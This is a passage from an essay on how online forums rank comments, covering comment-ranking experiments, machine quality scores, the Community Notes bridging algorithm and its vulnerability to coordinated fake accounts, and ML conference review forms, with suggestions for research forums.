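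Forecasts about AI are at the far end of this range. If a commenter gives a 70 per cent chance that AI systems will do most office work by 2035, readers can't test the claim like a programmer, who can reject a line of code after one failed run. The outcome in 2035 won't settle whether the forecast was good either, because well-calibrated 70 per cent forecasts should fail about three times in ten. A reader would need about 180 resolved 70 per cent forecasts from the same person to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that they come true only 60 per cent of the time.

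Until then, a forecast can be useful for other reasons, such as pointing readers to evidence they had missed, even if they reject the number. But a reader who sees only the word "useful", with no test for it, may well judge the forecast by whether it sounds right, which brings agreement into the vote again. It would be better to ask readers of such threads whether the comment gave them a reason or a fact they hadn't considered.

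Some questions in AI safety are much closer to programming questions because readers can check the answer, such as whether a proof holds or whether published code reproduces an experiment's results. On these questions, an accepted answer from someone who has done the check would be better evidence than another fifty votes from people who haven't. Acceptance means much less when the asker of an open question picks the forecast they like best, so a forum that adopted the tick would do better to offer it only on questions someone can test.

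## Facebook and news comments: ranking by judged quality

Nobody can test a comment on a political article the way a programmer can test an answer by running the code. A site could instead ask people to judge a large sample of comments and train software to imitate them. The software could then score a new comment before anybody votes on it.

Ranking by such a score would probably order comments differently from ranking by votes. *HotComment* (2026) summarises earlier research in which constructive, well-reasoned comments often weren't the ones with the most likes or replies. *The Language of Approval* (2025), an analysis of 11 million posts in 100 Reddit communities, found that posts full of questions had about 30 per cent lower odds of a good reception, and that posts with tentative language also did worse. A score that rewarded curiosity or caution would therefore rank some posts higher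 than Reddit's voters do.

### How the order affects what people write next

In the summer of 2016, Facebook tested two ways of ordering the comments on large public pages. One put the newest comments first, and the other favoured comments that had received more feedback from other users, such as likes. In *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square*, Berry and Taylor (2017) used software to score the quality of the comments people saw and those they then wrote. The scores didn't affect the order, so the experiment compared popularity with recency and used judged quality only to measure the results.

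To build the score, the researchers had 23 raters grade a sample of 100,000 comments from 1 to 5. Spam and aggressive comments got a 1, and a comment got a 3 if it kept the conversation going with an original thought, question or opinion. Anything from 3 upwards counted as "high quality", a low standard for a research forum. The researchers used only comments on which two raters agreed, and trained a neural network to predict the verdict from the text. It scored a high-quality comment above a low-quality one about 90 per cent of the time. But it averaged numbers representing each word, so word order didn't affect the score. This meant it could detect the vocabulary of a thoughtful comment but not whether the conclusion followed.

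Facebook randomised the comment order separately for each of 45.4 million combinations of viewer and post, so the same person could see one post's comments newest first and another's ordered by feedback. Ordering by feedback raised the average predicted quality of the top comments from 0.2 to 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also led people to like more comments. They didn't write significantly more, but their new comments were 50 per cent more likely to count as high quality.

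Some of this improvement may have little to do with better arguments. Facebook users often post a comment with only a friend's name, which notifies the friend. These comments get few likes and low scores, so ordering by feedback pushes them down. People who no longer saw a list of names may have posted fewer names themselves. The published results don't separate this effect from an improvement in what people argued.

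The gain could also have come from better writers joining in more often. To check this, Berry and Taylor took people who had written at least ten comments in the two weeks before the test and divided them into quarters by the quality of those comments. In every quarter, ordering by feedback raised the quality of new comments and hardly changed their number. So the same people wrote better, at least among fairly regular commenters.

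Berry and Taylor think readers picked up a social norm, much as people drop less litter where the ground is clean. New comments were on average 5 per cent less similar to the comments their writers had seen, so readers weren't simply copying the wording above them. Only the best quarter of commenters wrote comments more similar to what they had read, perhaps because they were answering it.

D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, found a similar pattern on Reddit. They studied people who commented both in political communities where users tended to admit the limits of their knowledge and in more arrogant ones. Among the more active of them, the odds that a comment was humble were about 46 per cent higher in the humbler communities, after controlling for its author, its topic and the comments just before it. This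 is weaker evidence than the Facebook experiment, because people may visit different communities in different moods.

Two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, seem to show the opposite, since hiding offensive content did not lead people to write less of it. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports both trials, each with 100,000 users. The first trial hid offensive comments after somebody reported them, which cut views of such comments by 12 per cent. The second hid content as soon as software scored it as toxic, which cut views of offensive posts by 95 per cent.

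Hiding 95 per cent of offensive content in the second trial changed the page far less than Facebook's treatment did, because only about one in 1,700 of the posts and one in 400 of the comments that people viewed in the comparison group were offensive. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what happens when most of the comments people see get better. Grüning and Katsaros stress a different explanation for why offenders carried on, which is that nobody told them their posts had been hidden. That may be right, though Facebook's commenters improved without any message about quality.

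### What readers thought of better comments

In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity*, Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024) of Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used machine-assigned scores to choose and order comments. They showed 460 American news readers comments from two New York Times articles, an opinion piece about politics and a list of restaurants. For each article, a control group saw ten comments in the newspaper's order. The other groups saw the ten that scored highest for constructiveness (specific or well-reasoned points without disrespect), for curiosity (questions meant to understand a person or topic better) or for personal stories.

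The table gives average ratings of the political comments on scales from 1 to 4. "Respect" measures how confident readers were that other commenters would treat them respectfully if they joined in.

| | Control | Curiosity | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 1.75 | 2.07 | 2.04 |
| Trustworthiness | 1.89 | 2.33 | 2.35 |
| Interest | 2.21 | 2.59 | 2.63 |
| Informativeness | 2.13 | 2.65 | 2.69 |

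All the differences from the control group were statistically significant except the effect of constructiveness on respect. But a score of 2.07 on the respect scale means roughly "not very confident". Personal stories made no significant difference under the political article, where some readers saw them as emotional or biased.

Under the restaurant article, no ranking significantly changed respect, trustworthiness or interest. Ranking by constructiveness or personal stories made the comments seem more informative, but ranking by curiosity didn't. Other people's questions are little help to readers who want to know where to eat. A forum would face the same problem if it used one quality score for every thread, since a good question helps in an open debate but doesn't answer someone who asked for a fact.

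About 115 people in each group rated the same ten comments per article, so the averages are fairly precise for those comments, but another political article might give a different result. Many readers complained that the constructive comments were too long, and one called them "a little exhausting".

The study measured only perceptions. Participants did not post comments, and none of the rankings significantly changed how likely they said they were to read the comments on a similar article. A section that looks more respectful might attract thoughtful people who had stayed away, but testing that would require a study in which people can post comments.

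In *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?*, Neubrander, Reiter-Haas and colleagues (2026) had 2,282 adults spend 15 minutes on a mock social network without knowing that the other users were AI bots. Some were told to be curious, and some of these also got a "Thought-provoking" button in place of "Like". Both groups asked more questions than participants who got neither change, and their posts were less toxic, though their comments weren't. They also liked and commented less often. Their ratings of their own intellectual humility didn't change, so a survey alone would not have detected the effect.

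### Re-ranking people's own feeds

Recent field experiments have used browser extensions to rearrange people's feeds on real social networks without needing the companies' permission. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in Science in 2025) reports a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 people. A language model identified posts expressing attitudes such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Moving these posts down the feed for a week made people feel 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), while adding more of them made people 2.5 degrees colder. Neither change significantly affected how much people posted or replied.

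In a larger and longer test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to see either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. The table shows the effects in standard deviations. A negative number in the first column means less hostility between parties, and a negative number in the second means people reported worse experiences on the sites. Asterisks mark significance at the 5 per cent level.

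| What the ranking favoured | Hostility between parties | Users' experience |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar qualities | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| The same, with insults and outrage moved down | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Posts that challenge political stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Posts a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| News from reliable and politically varied sources | −0.044* | −0.068* |

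Taken together, the five alternatives reduced hostility by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 49th percentile. The alternative in the first row is the closest to ranking by judged quality, and its effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The software moved the average item by about 30 per cent of the length of the list, so nearly unchanged feeds don't explain the result. But it worked only on desktop computers, and people do much of their reading on phones.

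The changes in time spent were small and give companies little reason to worry about losing users. On average, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X.

Neither experiment shows whether people argued better. Warmer feelings towards opponents may help a debate, but people can like one another and still reason badly. Stray and colleagues collected 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote, but left it to a companion study to examine whether these became less toxic. The Facebook experiment is therefore the best evidence here that ranking can improve what people write.

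### Who decides what is good

The main objection to ranking by judged quality is that whoever defines or trains the score decides what counts as a good argument. Facebook gave its raters a deliberately loose "know it when you see it" standard. Jigsaw recorded what share of three to ten raters thought a comment was constructive, and trained its software to predict that share. Such a score predicts how a small panel would vote. If the raters find arguments for their own side better reasoned, the software will learn this halo effect and apply it to every comment on the site.

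The choice of standard can also favour one side. D'Alonzo and colleagues cite arguments that civility discourages justified anger and leads people to avoid difficult subjects such as racism. They prefer intellectual humility, which allows anger. But this standard is biased against certainty, because their definition of arrogance includes strong, definitive language that doesn't acknowledge other views. Someone who writes "the proof fails at line three" could be rated lower even if the proof does fail there.

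People also find these qualities hard to recognise. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three researchers who labelled Reddit comments scored 0.87 on whether a writer had acknowledged an opinion as personal, for example by saying "I think", but only 0.36 on condescension and 0.22 on closed-mindedness. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion.

Machine judges have this problem too, and they also make mistakes of their own. D'Alonzo and colleagues compared the language model GPT-4.1 with a classifier built on Perspective, Jigsaw's widely used tool for scoring comments. On a measure that combines false alarms with missed cases, where 1 is perfect, GPT-4.1 scored 0.56 at finding arrogant comments and the Perspective classifier scored 0.23. GPT-4.1 still labelled about 40 per cent of arrogant comments, and about 40 per cent of humble ones, as neutral. Newer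 models would probably do better, but a site would still have to decide which standard to apply.

Some of the judges' preferences are about style. Stray and colleagues had to drop a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly responded to length. Neubrander and colleagues warn that punctuation can change Perspective's scores, so they controlled for question marks when measuring curiosity. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) found that an AI search system selecting Reddit comments favoured those with links, even among direct replies to the post. A search engine doesn't judge arguments, and a link may well lead to good evidence. But if a forum ranked comments this way, writers would soon learn to add links whether or not they supported the point.

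A model can also give higher scores to writing in its own style. In an experiment by D'Alonzo and colleagues, GPT-4.1 checked people's draft comments and suggested humbler versions, which people could post unchanged. The same model then scored the resulting comments. A higher score might mean that people had become humbler, or that GPT-4.1 scored its own wording more highly. Human raters who didn't know which comments had received suggestions would be a better check.

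None of these studies directly tested whether machine judges prefer one political side. Saltz and colleagues found that ranking by constructiveness made commenters seem more favourable to Republicans but did not significantly change how they seemed to regard Democrats. The software may have removed insults aimed at Republicans, or it may have selected different opinions. Testing a judge on pairs of comments with matching arguments but opposite conclusions could distinguish these explanations. If the judge preferred one side in 55 per cent of pairs, about 780 pairs would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that preference.

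Defenders of quality scores can fairly reply that no order is neutral. Showing the newest comments first favours people who post often, and ranking by votes favours whatever the majority likes. Critics can at least test a published definition of quality. Sites could also let readers choose the order. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. This gives readers more control, but most people leave settings alone, so whoever sets the default would still make most of the decisions. When Nextdoor gave users a switch to bring back hidden comments, they used it less than 1 per cent of the times they saw it. A site could also require approval from groups that usually disagree, as Community Notes does.

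The objection is stronger on an AI safety forum. The strongest language models come from companies whose products and conduct the users are debating, so a company's training choices could affect which criticisms of it people see. Tone is also a poor guide to quality there, because a polite, carefully hedged comment can be wrong about the experiment it discusses. I would use a machine's score only to give new comments a fair chance of being read before they have many votes, and keep it separate from karma. The forum could publish the scoring standard and show each commenter their score, so they would know what to dispute.

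## Community Notes: separating viewpoint from helpfulness by calculation

LessWrong asks readers whether they agree with a comment. X, formerly Twitter, instead infers from people's past ratings how much a new rating reflects their viewpoint. It does this for Community Notes, the short corrections that volunteers write for misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows it to the public only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. This approach is called bridging. Twitter started the project in January 2021 as Birdwatch, and Meta adopted X's published algorithm for its own sites in 2025.

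Birdwatch first used a supermajority rule, under which at least 84 per cent of a note's ratings had to be "helpful". If 85 per cent of the raters share a viewpoint, they can meet that threshold without any "helpful" ratings from anyone else.

### How the model works

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that replaced this rule. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0, with 0.5 now standing for "somewhat helpful". The model predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

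predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is how much more generous this rater is than others.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness, meaning the part of its ratings that the other terms can't explain.
- f_u is the rater's viewpoint, a single positive or negative number.
- f_n is the note's viewpoint on the same scale.

The first three terms are called intercepts, and the last two are called factors. The product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints raises the predicted rating when their signs match and lowers it when they differ. The software assigns similar viewpoints to people who have rated the same notes in similar ways. The resulting scale mostly matches political orientation, even though the software isn't given data on who is on the left or right.

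The ratings of one note can be plotted on a graph, with the raters' viewpoints along the bottom. After subtracting μ and each rater's generosity, the software fits a straight line through the points, with slope f_n and height i_n at viewpoint zero. The line is steep if only one side likes the note, and high and flat if both sides do.

The software looks for the values that minimize the squared errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor, so explaining a rating by helpfulness is penalized five times as heavily as explaining it by viewpoint.

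Suppose everyone who rates a note has viewpoint +1 and calls it helpful. If μ is 0.15 and i_u is 0, the model has 0.85 left to explain. Raising i_n or f_n by the same amount fits these ratings equally well, so they can't show whether the note is good or merely on the raters' side. The penalties therefore determine the split between i_n and f_n, and the total penalty is smallest when f_n is five times as large as i_n. If the penalty applies once per rating, i_n is only about 0.14.

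Now suppose half the raters are at +1 and half at −1, and all of them call the note helpful. Viewpoint can't explain this, because a nonzero slope would improve the fit for one side and worsen it for the other. The model therefore raises the note's intercept, i_n, to about 0.74. Wojcik and colleagues penalized intercepts heavily because they thought showing a bad note was worse than missing a good one.

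In the 2022 version, a note became "helpful" if i_n was at least 0.40 and "not helpful" if it was −0.08 or lower. Anything in between needed more ratings.

### Two notes with the same average

Take two notes in a pool where 85 per cent of raters have viewpoint +1 and the rest have −1. As before, μ is 0.15 and i_u is 0.

| | i_n | f_n | Rating from +1 | Rating from −1 | Average in this pool | Average in an evenly split pool |
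|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Note B | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.85 | −0.35 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The predicted rating of −0.35 means that raters at −1 would firmly reject note B. It is lower than any rating a person can give because a straight-line model can predict values outside the rating scale. Both notes average 0.67, so a system that used the plain average would treat them alike. Under Community Notes, only A passes the threshold of 0.40.

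In this example, i_n measures the average rating a note would get from an evenly split pool, minus μ (last column). In effect, X estimates how the vote would have gone if the two sides had turned out in equal numbers.

### What X uses now

The core of the live system has changed little. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that the penalties are still 0.15 and 0.03 and the threshold for showing a note is still 0.40. A note's viewpoint must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a test note B would also fail. The cut-off for "not helpful" is now about −0.05. X recalculates the model every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, and locks each note's status after two weeks. Since November 2025, a second model has been able to publish some notes with fewer ratings.

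One detail makes the threshold of 0.40 stricter than it looks. X now applies the penalty as a fixed amount per note, which has the same effect as starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. If a note has k real ratings, and r is the average part of them that generosity and viewpoint don't explain, then

i_n = r × k / (k + 9).

With 10 ratings, r has to be about 0.76 for the note to pass, but with 100 ratings 0.44 is enough. Whether a note passes therefore depends on how many people rated it as well as how much they liked it. Laprevotte looked at unpublished notes that met the core model's other conditions and found that a third of them, nearly 179,000, would pass if they got enough further ratings of the same kind. Many will never get them, because people have stopped rating those notes. Under the formula, a mildly favourable rating can also lower a note's score,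 by adding more to k than to the total.

### Tests on readers

Wojcik and colleagues tested the method in a December 2021 survey by showing 7,387 Twitter users a misleading post with or without a note. Those who saw notes chosen by the bridging model were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the post's claim than those who saw no note, compared with 22 per cent for notes chosen by the supermajority rule. Readers also found the bridging model's choices more helpful than those of simpler rules, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

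A second survey, of 15,935 people in April 2022, found a smaller reduction of about 26 per cent. The team had used the first survey to choose among several algorithms, so the 41 per cent reduction for the chosen one was probably partly luck. The second survey also included notes that scored somewhat below the threshold for public display, which would have weakened the effect. The supermajority rule wasn't part of the second survey, so the evidence that bridging beats plain voting comes from one survey with 38 notes.

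The surveys also asked whether the post was accurate. Seeing a note did not significantly change the answers, even though it made people less likely to agree with the post's claim. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accept the correction but still call the post accurate because it expresses what they see as a larger truth. LessWrong's users argued over whether to label a button "agree" or "true", and this result suggests that the choice can matter a good deal.

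When Twitter showed notes to a random group of users, those users were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or repost the posts with notes. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, followed 40,074 posts and compared those that received a note with similar posts that didn't. After a note appeared, reposts fell by 45.7 per cent and likes by 43.5 per cent. Both studies show that notes reduce engagement, but because they only compare a note with no note, they don't establish that bridging is the best way to select notes.

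### Late notes and missing notes

Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduced reposts by only 11.4 per cent and likes by only 13.0 per cent over a post's whole life, because most people had seen the post before the note appeared. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, reports a median delay of more than 15 hours in its *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025). In its case study of two hurricanes, only 10 per cent of the popular false claims it sampled got a visible note.

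Most proposed notes never appear. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) counted 1.85 million notes up to January 2025, of which 7.9 per cent had "helpful" status and 88.1 per cent were still waiting for more ratings. The share of posts that get a visible note is a little higher, because several people may write notes on the same post. De et al. (2024) put it at 12.5 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note.

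AI has made notes easier to write, but human raters still decide which ones appear, and their time is now the main constraint. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that a single AI system run by X's team wrote 52 per cent of the notes that X showed in June 2026. A note needs about ten ratings to have a realistic chance of appearing, and 54 per cent of undecided notes have fewer. The AI system therefore deletes its notes when the first few ratings look bad, to save raters' time.

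Community Notes leaves some posts without a note by design. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes alongside data on political ideology in 13 countries. They found that the algorithm identifies the main political divide well, and they argue that it therefore leaves the most divisive posts without enough correction. A false claim about an election may most need a note when one side is least willing to rate any such note helpful. Wojcik and colleagues had warned of this risk, saying that in an extreme case the system might be good only at choosing notes on trivial topics, though they thought it had done better in practice.

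### One number for everybody's viewpoint

The model gives each person a single viewpoint, so it can account for only one divide. Suppose people differ on both economic policy and a foreign war, and the model has learned the economic divide. A one-sided note about the war could then pass because that side has both socialist and free-market supporters.

In 2022, the Community Notes team used one dimension because it had little data, and adding a second lowered the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. The team expected to add more as the project grew, but X still uses one. Selvam and colleagues give a better reason for this, which is that the next dimension might capture a difference in taste, such as whether people enjoy jokes. X would then require notes to appeal to both people who like humour and people who don't.

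### Faking agreement across the divide

Plain voting is easy to rig with enough fake accounts. Bridging makes this harder because the accounts have to appear to disagree, but Selvam and colleagues showed how to fake this disagreement. Each account first rates ordinary notes as someone with a chosen viewpoint would. Once the accounts are spread along the viewpoint scale, they all rate the target note helpful, and the model counts this as agreement between opponents. In a simulation, the model placed 100 accounts that had each rated 100 notes at viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4.

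Selvam and colleagues estimated how many extra ratings it would take to push a note over 0.40. Fewer than ten were enough for up to 10.7 per cent of the notes that scored below the median and already had at least ten ratings. That figure assumes that attackers can place accounts anywhere from −1 to 1, and it falls to 7.0 per cent within the narrower range that the simulation reached. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected, with scores below −0.05, could be pushed over 0.40 with so few ratings. Manipulating one note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for phone numbers to verify ten accounts.

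They also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. If everyone who likes a note is slightly to the left, one "not helpful" rating from someone much further left tilts the fitted line and raises its height at zero. This should be rare, but a forum would have trouble explaining it to an author.

The study tested only the core model, and X has other defences, such as checks for accounts that often rate the same notes. In response to the study, X added a check that compares a note's overall score with its score from contributors X asked to rate it, and blocks the note if the two differ too much. An attacker can't choose whom X will ask, so if X asked 1 per cent of accounts, the attack would need about a hundred times as many accounts. Four of the study's seven authors work on Community Notes, which gave them unusual access but also a stake in how secure it appears.

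Blocking a note seems to be easier than promoting one. In Laprevotte's simulations of the existing system, a single established account could suppress 24.4 per cent of the notes it targeted, while five working together could promote only 4.0 per cent. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note "not helpful". The note, which had already appeared under one of the channel's false claims, lost its helpful status about a day later. The journalists found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. They can't show that the appeals caused the loss, since notes can also lose this status through ordinary ratings.

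Influence can be very uneven even when nobody cheats. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reran X's algorithm with altered ratings and found that a small group, the most active and polarised raters, had a disproportionate effect on which notes passed.

### Raters who disagree with the result

Designers of a rating system may also want to give more influence to people who rate well, and the obvious test is whether their ratings match the final result. The 2022 version of the model ran twice. After the first run, it dropped anyone whose early ratings had matched the results less than 66 per cent of the time. In September 2022, Twitter also gave contributors a public score that rose when their ratings matched the result and fell when they didn't. New contributors needed a high enough score before they could write notes.

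Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, argue that this taught people to guess what the majority would say. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side of the scale fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and those who remained there moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active both before and after, the correlation between how well a note matched a rater's viewpoint and how that person rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial subjects also attracted relatively fewer notes.

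More encouragingly, the fall in the correlation could also mean that people had begun to rate notes on their helpfulness instead of their politics, which is the goal of a system for separating quality from agreement. The drift towards the majority's side fits the paper's explanation better. But Twitter also began showing notes to all its American users that October and changed owners at the end of the month, and either event could have altered who took part and how.

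Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by consistency instead. Their method fits the usual model, then measures how far each person's ratings stray from the model's predictions. It weights each person by the inverse of the variance of these errors, so someone with a variance of 0.05 counts four times as much as someone with 0.20. A rater who always disagrees with the majority keeps full influence as long as the disagreement is predictable. In their tests, this method predicted new ratings better than X's did.

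The proposal removes the penalty for dissent, which is an improvement, but by rewarding predictability it may penalize independence. Someone who checks the sources, and sometimes sides with the opposing camp as a result, could lose voting weight because they are harder to predict than someone who always votes for their own side.

### Whether a research forum has enough votes

A forum could find the main divide among its users with far fewer raters than X's 1.5 million. In its first 45 weeks, Birdwatch had 15,368 notes and 7,544 raters, and half of the notes had four ratings or fewer. After dropping notes and raters with too few ratings, the team fitted the model to 7,088 notes and 3,261 raters. A large research forum with several years of votes might have as much data.

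Scoring a single comment is harder because the model needs votes from both camps, and a comment on the EA Forum may get only 11 karma votes. If a tenth of a forum's voters belonged to the smaller camp, a comment with 11 votes would have about a 31 per cent chance of getting none from that camp. The model would then have to estimate that camp's opinion of the comment without any of its votes.

The imbalance also makes larger totals less informative. If the two camps' votes are equally noisy and the penalties are small, a pool with a voters in one camp and b in the other gives about as precise an estimate of i_n as

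4 / (1/a + 1/b)

voters from an evenly split pool. A hundred voters divided 85 to 15 are worth about 51, and a hundred divided 95 to 5 are worth only 19. X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. With a split of 95 to 5, a comment that everybody liked would need about 80 votes on average to get four from the smaller side. Only a forum's most popular comments and posts are likely to reach such numbers.

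### Whether the camps are stable

On X, someone's ratings of notes about immigration help to predict their ratings of notes about taxes, because people divide along similar political lines on both. A researcher's view on one question about AI predicts their views on other AI questions less well. For example, two researchers may both expect a catastrophe but disagree about whether studying a model's internal workings will help.

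The largest divide in a forum's votes might be between people who defend the community's leaders and people who criticise them, rather than between different views on research, since arguments about leaders attract many votes on the EA Forum. Bridging would then favour technical comments that both groups liked. This might do no harm, but it wouldn't bring together people with different views of AI.

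A forum could check this without changing what anyone sees. It could fit the model to votes on half of its subjects, then test whether the resulting viewpoints predict votes on the other half. It could also repeat the calculation for different years. If the viewpoints predicted little, or people changed sides from year to year, the forum would have no stable camps to bridge. Moderators should also read the comments at each end of the scale to work out what it represents, because the calculation doesn't identify this.

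### Whether bridging would bury a correct minority view

Bridging requires broad approval, but it can still show unpopular comments from a minority large enough to form its own camp. Suppose 100 people rate a comment, 85 with a viewpoint of +1 and 15 with a viewpoint of −1, and everyone in the author's camp calls it helpful. The table shows how many people in the other camp must also call it helpful for it to pass, using X's current penalties and the same μ and i_u as before.

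| Rule | Comment by the larger camp | Comment by the smaller camp |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of all ratings | 0 of 15 | 36 of 85 |
| At least 84 per cent of all ratings | 0 of 15 | 69 of 85 |
| Bridging model | 4 of 15 | 22 of 85 |

Under the bridging model, either camp needs support from roughly a quarter of the other. Under the two plain voting rules, the larger camp needs no outside support and the smaller one needs a lot. A correct minority view therefore has a better chance with bridging, provided that some of its opponents will rate a good argument as helpful even if they don't accept it. If none will, the view scores about 0.29 and fails. This calculation leaves out X's extra checks, which could make the test harder to pass.

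The same arithmetic lets a small camp block a correct comment. If 85 people have checked a proof and 12 of the other 15 reject it for bad reasons, the proof is still blocked.

Bridging doesn't help a researcher who is right about something that hardly anyone else believes yet. No camp shares the view, so people at both ends of the scale will rate the comment low, and i_n will be low because viewpoint doesn't explain their ratings. In a young field, this kind of minority view may matter most, and it depends on readers being willing to upvote an argument before they believe it.

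A forum that already collects agreement votes could use bridging in a simpler way. It could use the agreement votes to identify groups of people who usually disagree, and the karma votes to check whether both groups valued a comment. It could then offer "valued by both sides" as an optional way to sort long, heated threads, where there are enough votes to calculate it. Comments that failed this test would keep their place in the normal order, so a lone dissenter would not be penalized. The site should avoid telling users which side it has put them on, since people who know their side may start voting with it.

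## Machine learning conferences: criterion scores, overall scores and discussion

Unlike Community Notes, which uses large numbers of quick ratings, research conferences ask three or four specialists to spend weeks on a paper and score several of its qualities separately on a form. Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at these conferences, and the best-known are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

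### The form and the decision

The current form from ICML (2026) asks each reviewer for six numbers:

| Score | Scale | What the reviewer judges |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1–4 | Whether the methods are right and the evidence supports the claims |
| Presentation | 1–4 | Whether the paper is clear and explains how it relates to earlier work |
| Significance | 1–4 | Whether the problem matters and others may build on the result |
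| Originality | 1–4 | Whether the paper offers new insights, methods or data |
| Overall recommendation | 1–6 | From strong reject to strong accept |
| Confidence | 1–5 | From an educated guess to complete certainty |

According to a note on the form, soundness is "distinct from impact", so a correct paper with a modest result can still get full marks for soundness. The overall score combines the two, since a 5 requires a technically solid paper with high impact in some area.

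The form doesn't ask whether the reviewer agrees with the paper. ICML also accepts position papers, which argue for a policy or a research priority, as many LessWrong posts do. Their reviewers rate how well a paper supports its position and how likely it is to start a useful discussion, and their form instructs them not to say whether they agree. The rule is sensible, but a reviewer who rejects the conclusion has to set that opinion aside or let it affect another score, whereas a LessWrong reader can record it with the agreement vote.

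An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, reads the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection to more senior chairs, with no formula for turning the six numbers into a decision. ICML (2026) tells area chairs to use the content of the reviews and not just average scores, but also to make sure their reasoning is "extra solid" if they go against the reviewers' consensus. NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) says chairs rarely overrule unanimous reviewers, and NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) says the area chairs' judgement "largely determines our program".

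The area chair's judgement therefore matters most, and the overall score constrains it more than any other number. ICML tried doing without scores in 2022, when reviewers weighed strengths and weaknesses only in words (*How to be a good meta-reviewer?*, ICML 2022).

*Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) gives some support for chairs giving confident reviewers more weight. At ICLR 2023, the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper was 0.24 at a confidence of 2 and 0.49 at a confidence of 5, though only 10 per cent of reviewers were that confident. If two separate panels of four scored the same papers, their averages would correlate at about 0.56 at a confidence of 2 and 0.79 at a confidence of 5.

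But confident reviewers also tend to give lower scores, and *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (2025) found that higher confidence was associated with less favourable decisions. Specialists may notice more faults, or people may feel more confident when they reject something. In either case, weighting scores by confidence would give critics extra influence.

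### How closely the scores move together

ICLR uses a similar form with three criteria: soundness, presentation and contribution. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, analysed 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026 and found that contribution accounted for 47 per cent of the three criteria's power to predict the overall score. Soundness came second and presentation last. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, also found that the overall score correlated most with contribution and then soundness in 2024 and 2025.

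Older figures from ACL 2017, a conference on language processing, look very different. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) lists their correlations with the overall score:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Substance | 0.59 |
| Clarity | 0.42 |
| Appropriateness | 0.30 |
| Impact | 0.16 |
| Meaningful comparison | 0.15 |
| Originality | 0.08 |
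| Soundness | 0.01 |

If reviewers formed a general impression and then scored every criterion to match it, all these correlations should be high. The ACL figures suggest that the halo effect is not that strong, although soundness could also show a low correlation if reviewers gave nearly every paper the same soundness score.

The ICLR scores fit a halo effect better. Papers chosen for talks averaged 3.21 for soundness, 3.19 for presentation and 3.13 for contribution, while withdrawn papers averaged 2.34, 2.40 and 2.08. But careful researchers probably also write more clearly and choose better problems. The overall score is supposed to reflect the criteria, so a high correlation between them isn't in itself a sign of bias.

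A better test would compare scores across reviewers. If soundness scores mainly measure the paper, a reviewer's soundness score should match other reviewers' soundness scores more closely than it matches the same reviewer's contribution score. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, report low agreement between ICLR reviewers on the individual criteria. This is consistent with a halo effect, but reviewers could also disagree because they noticed different things.

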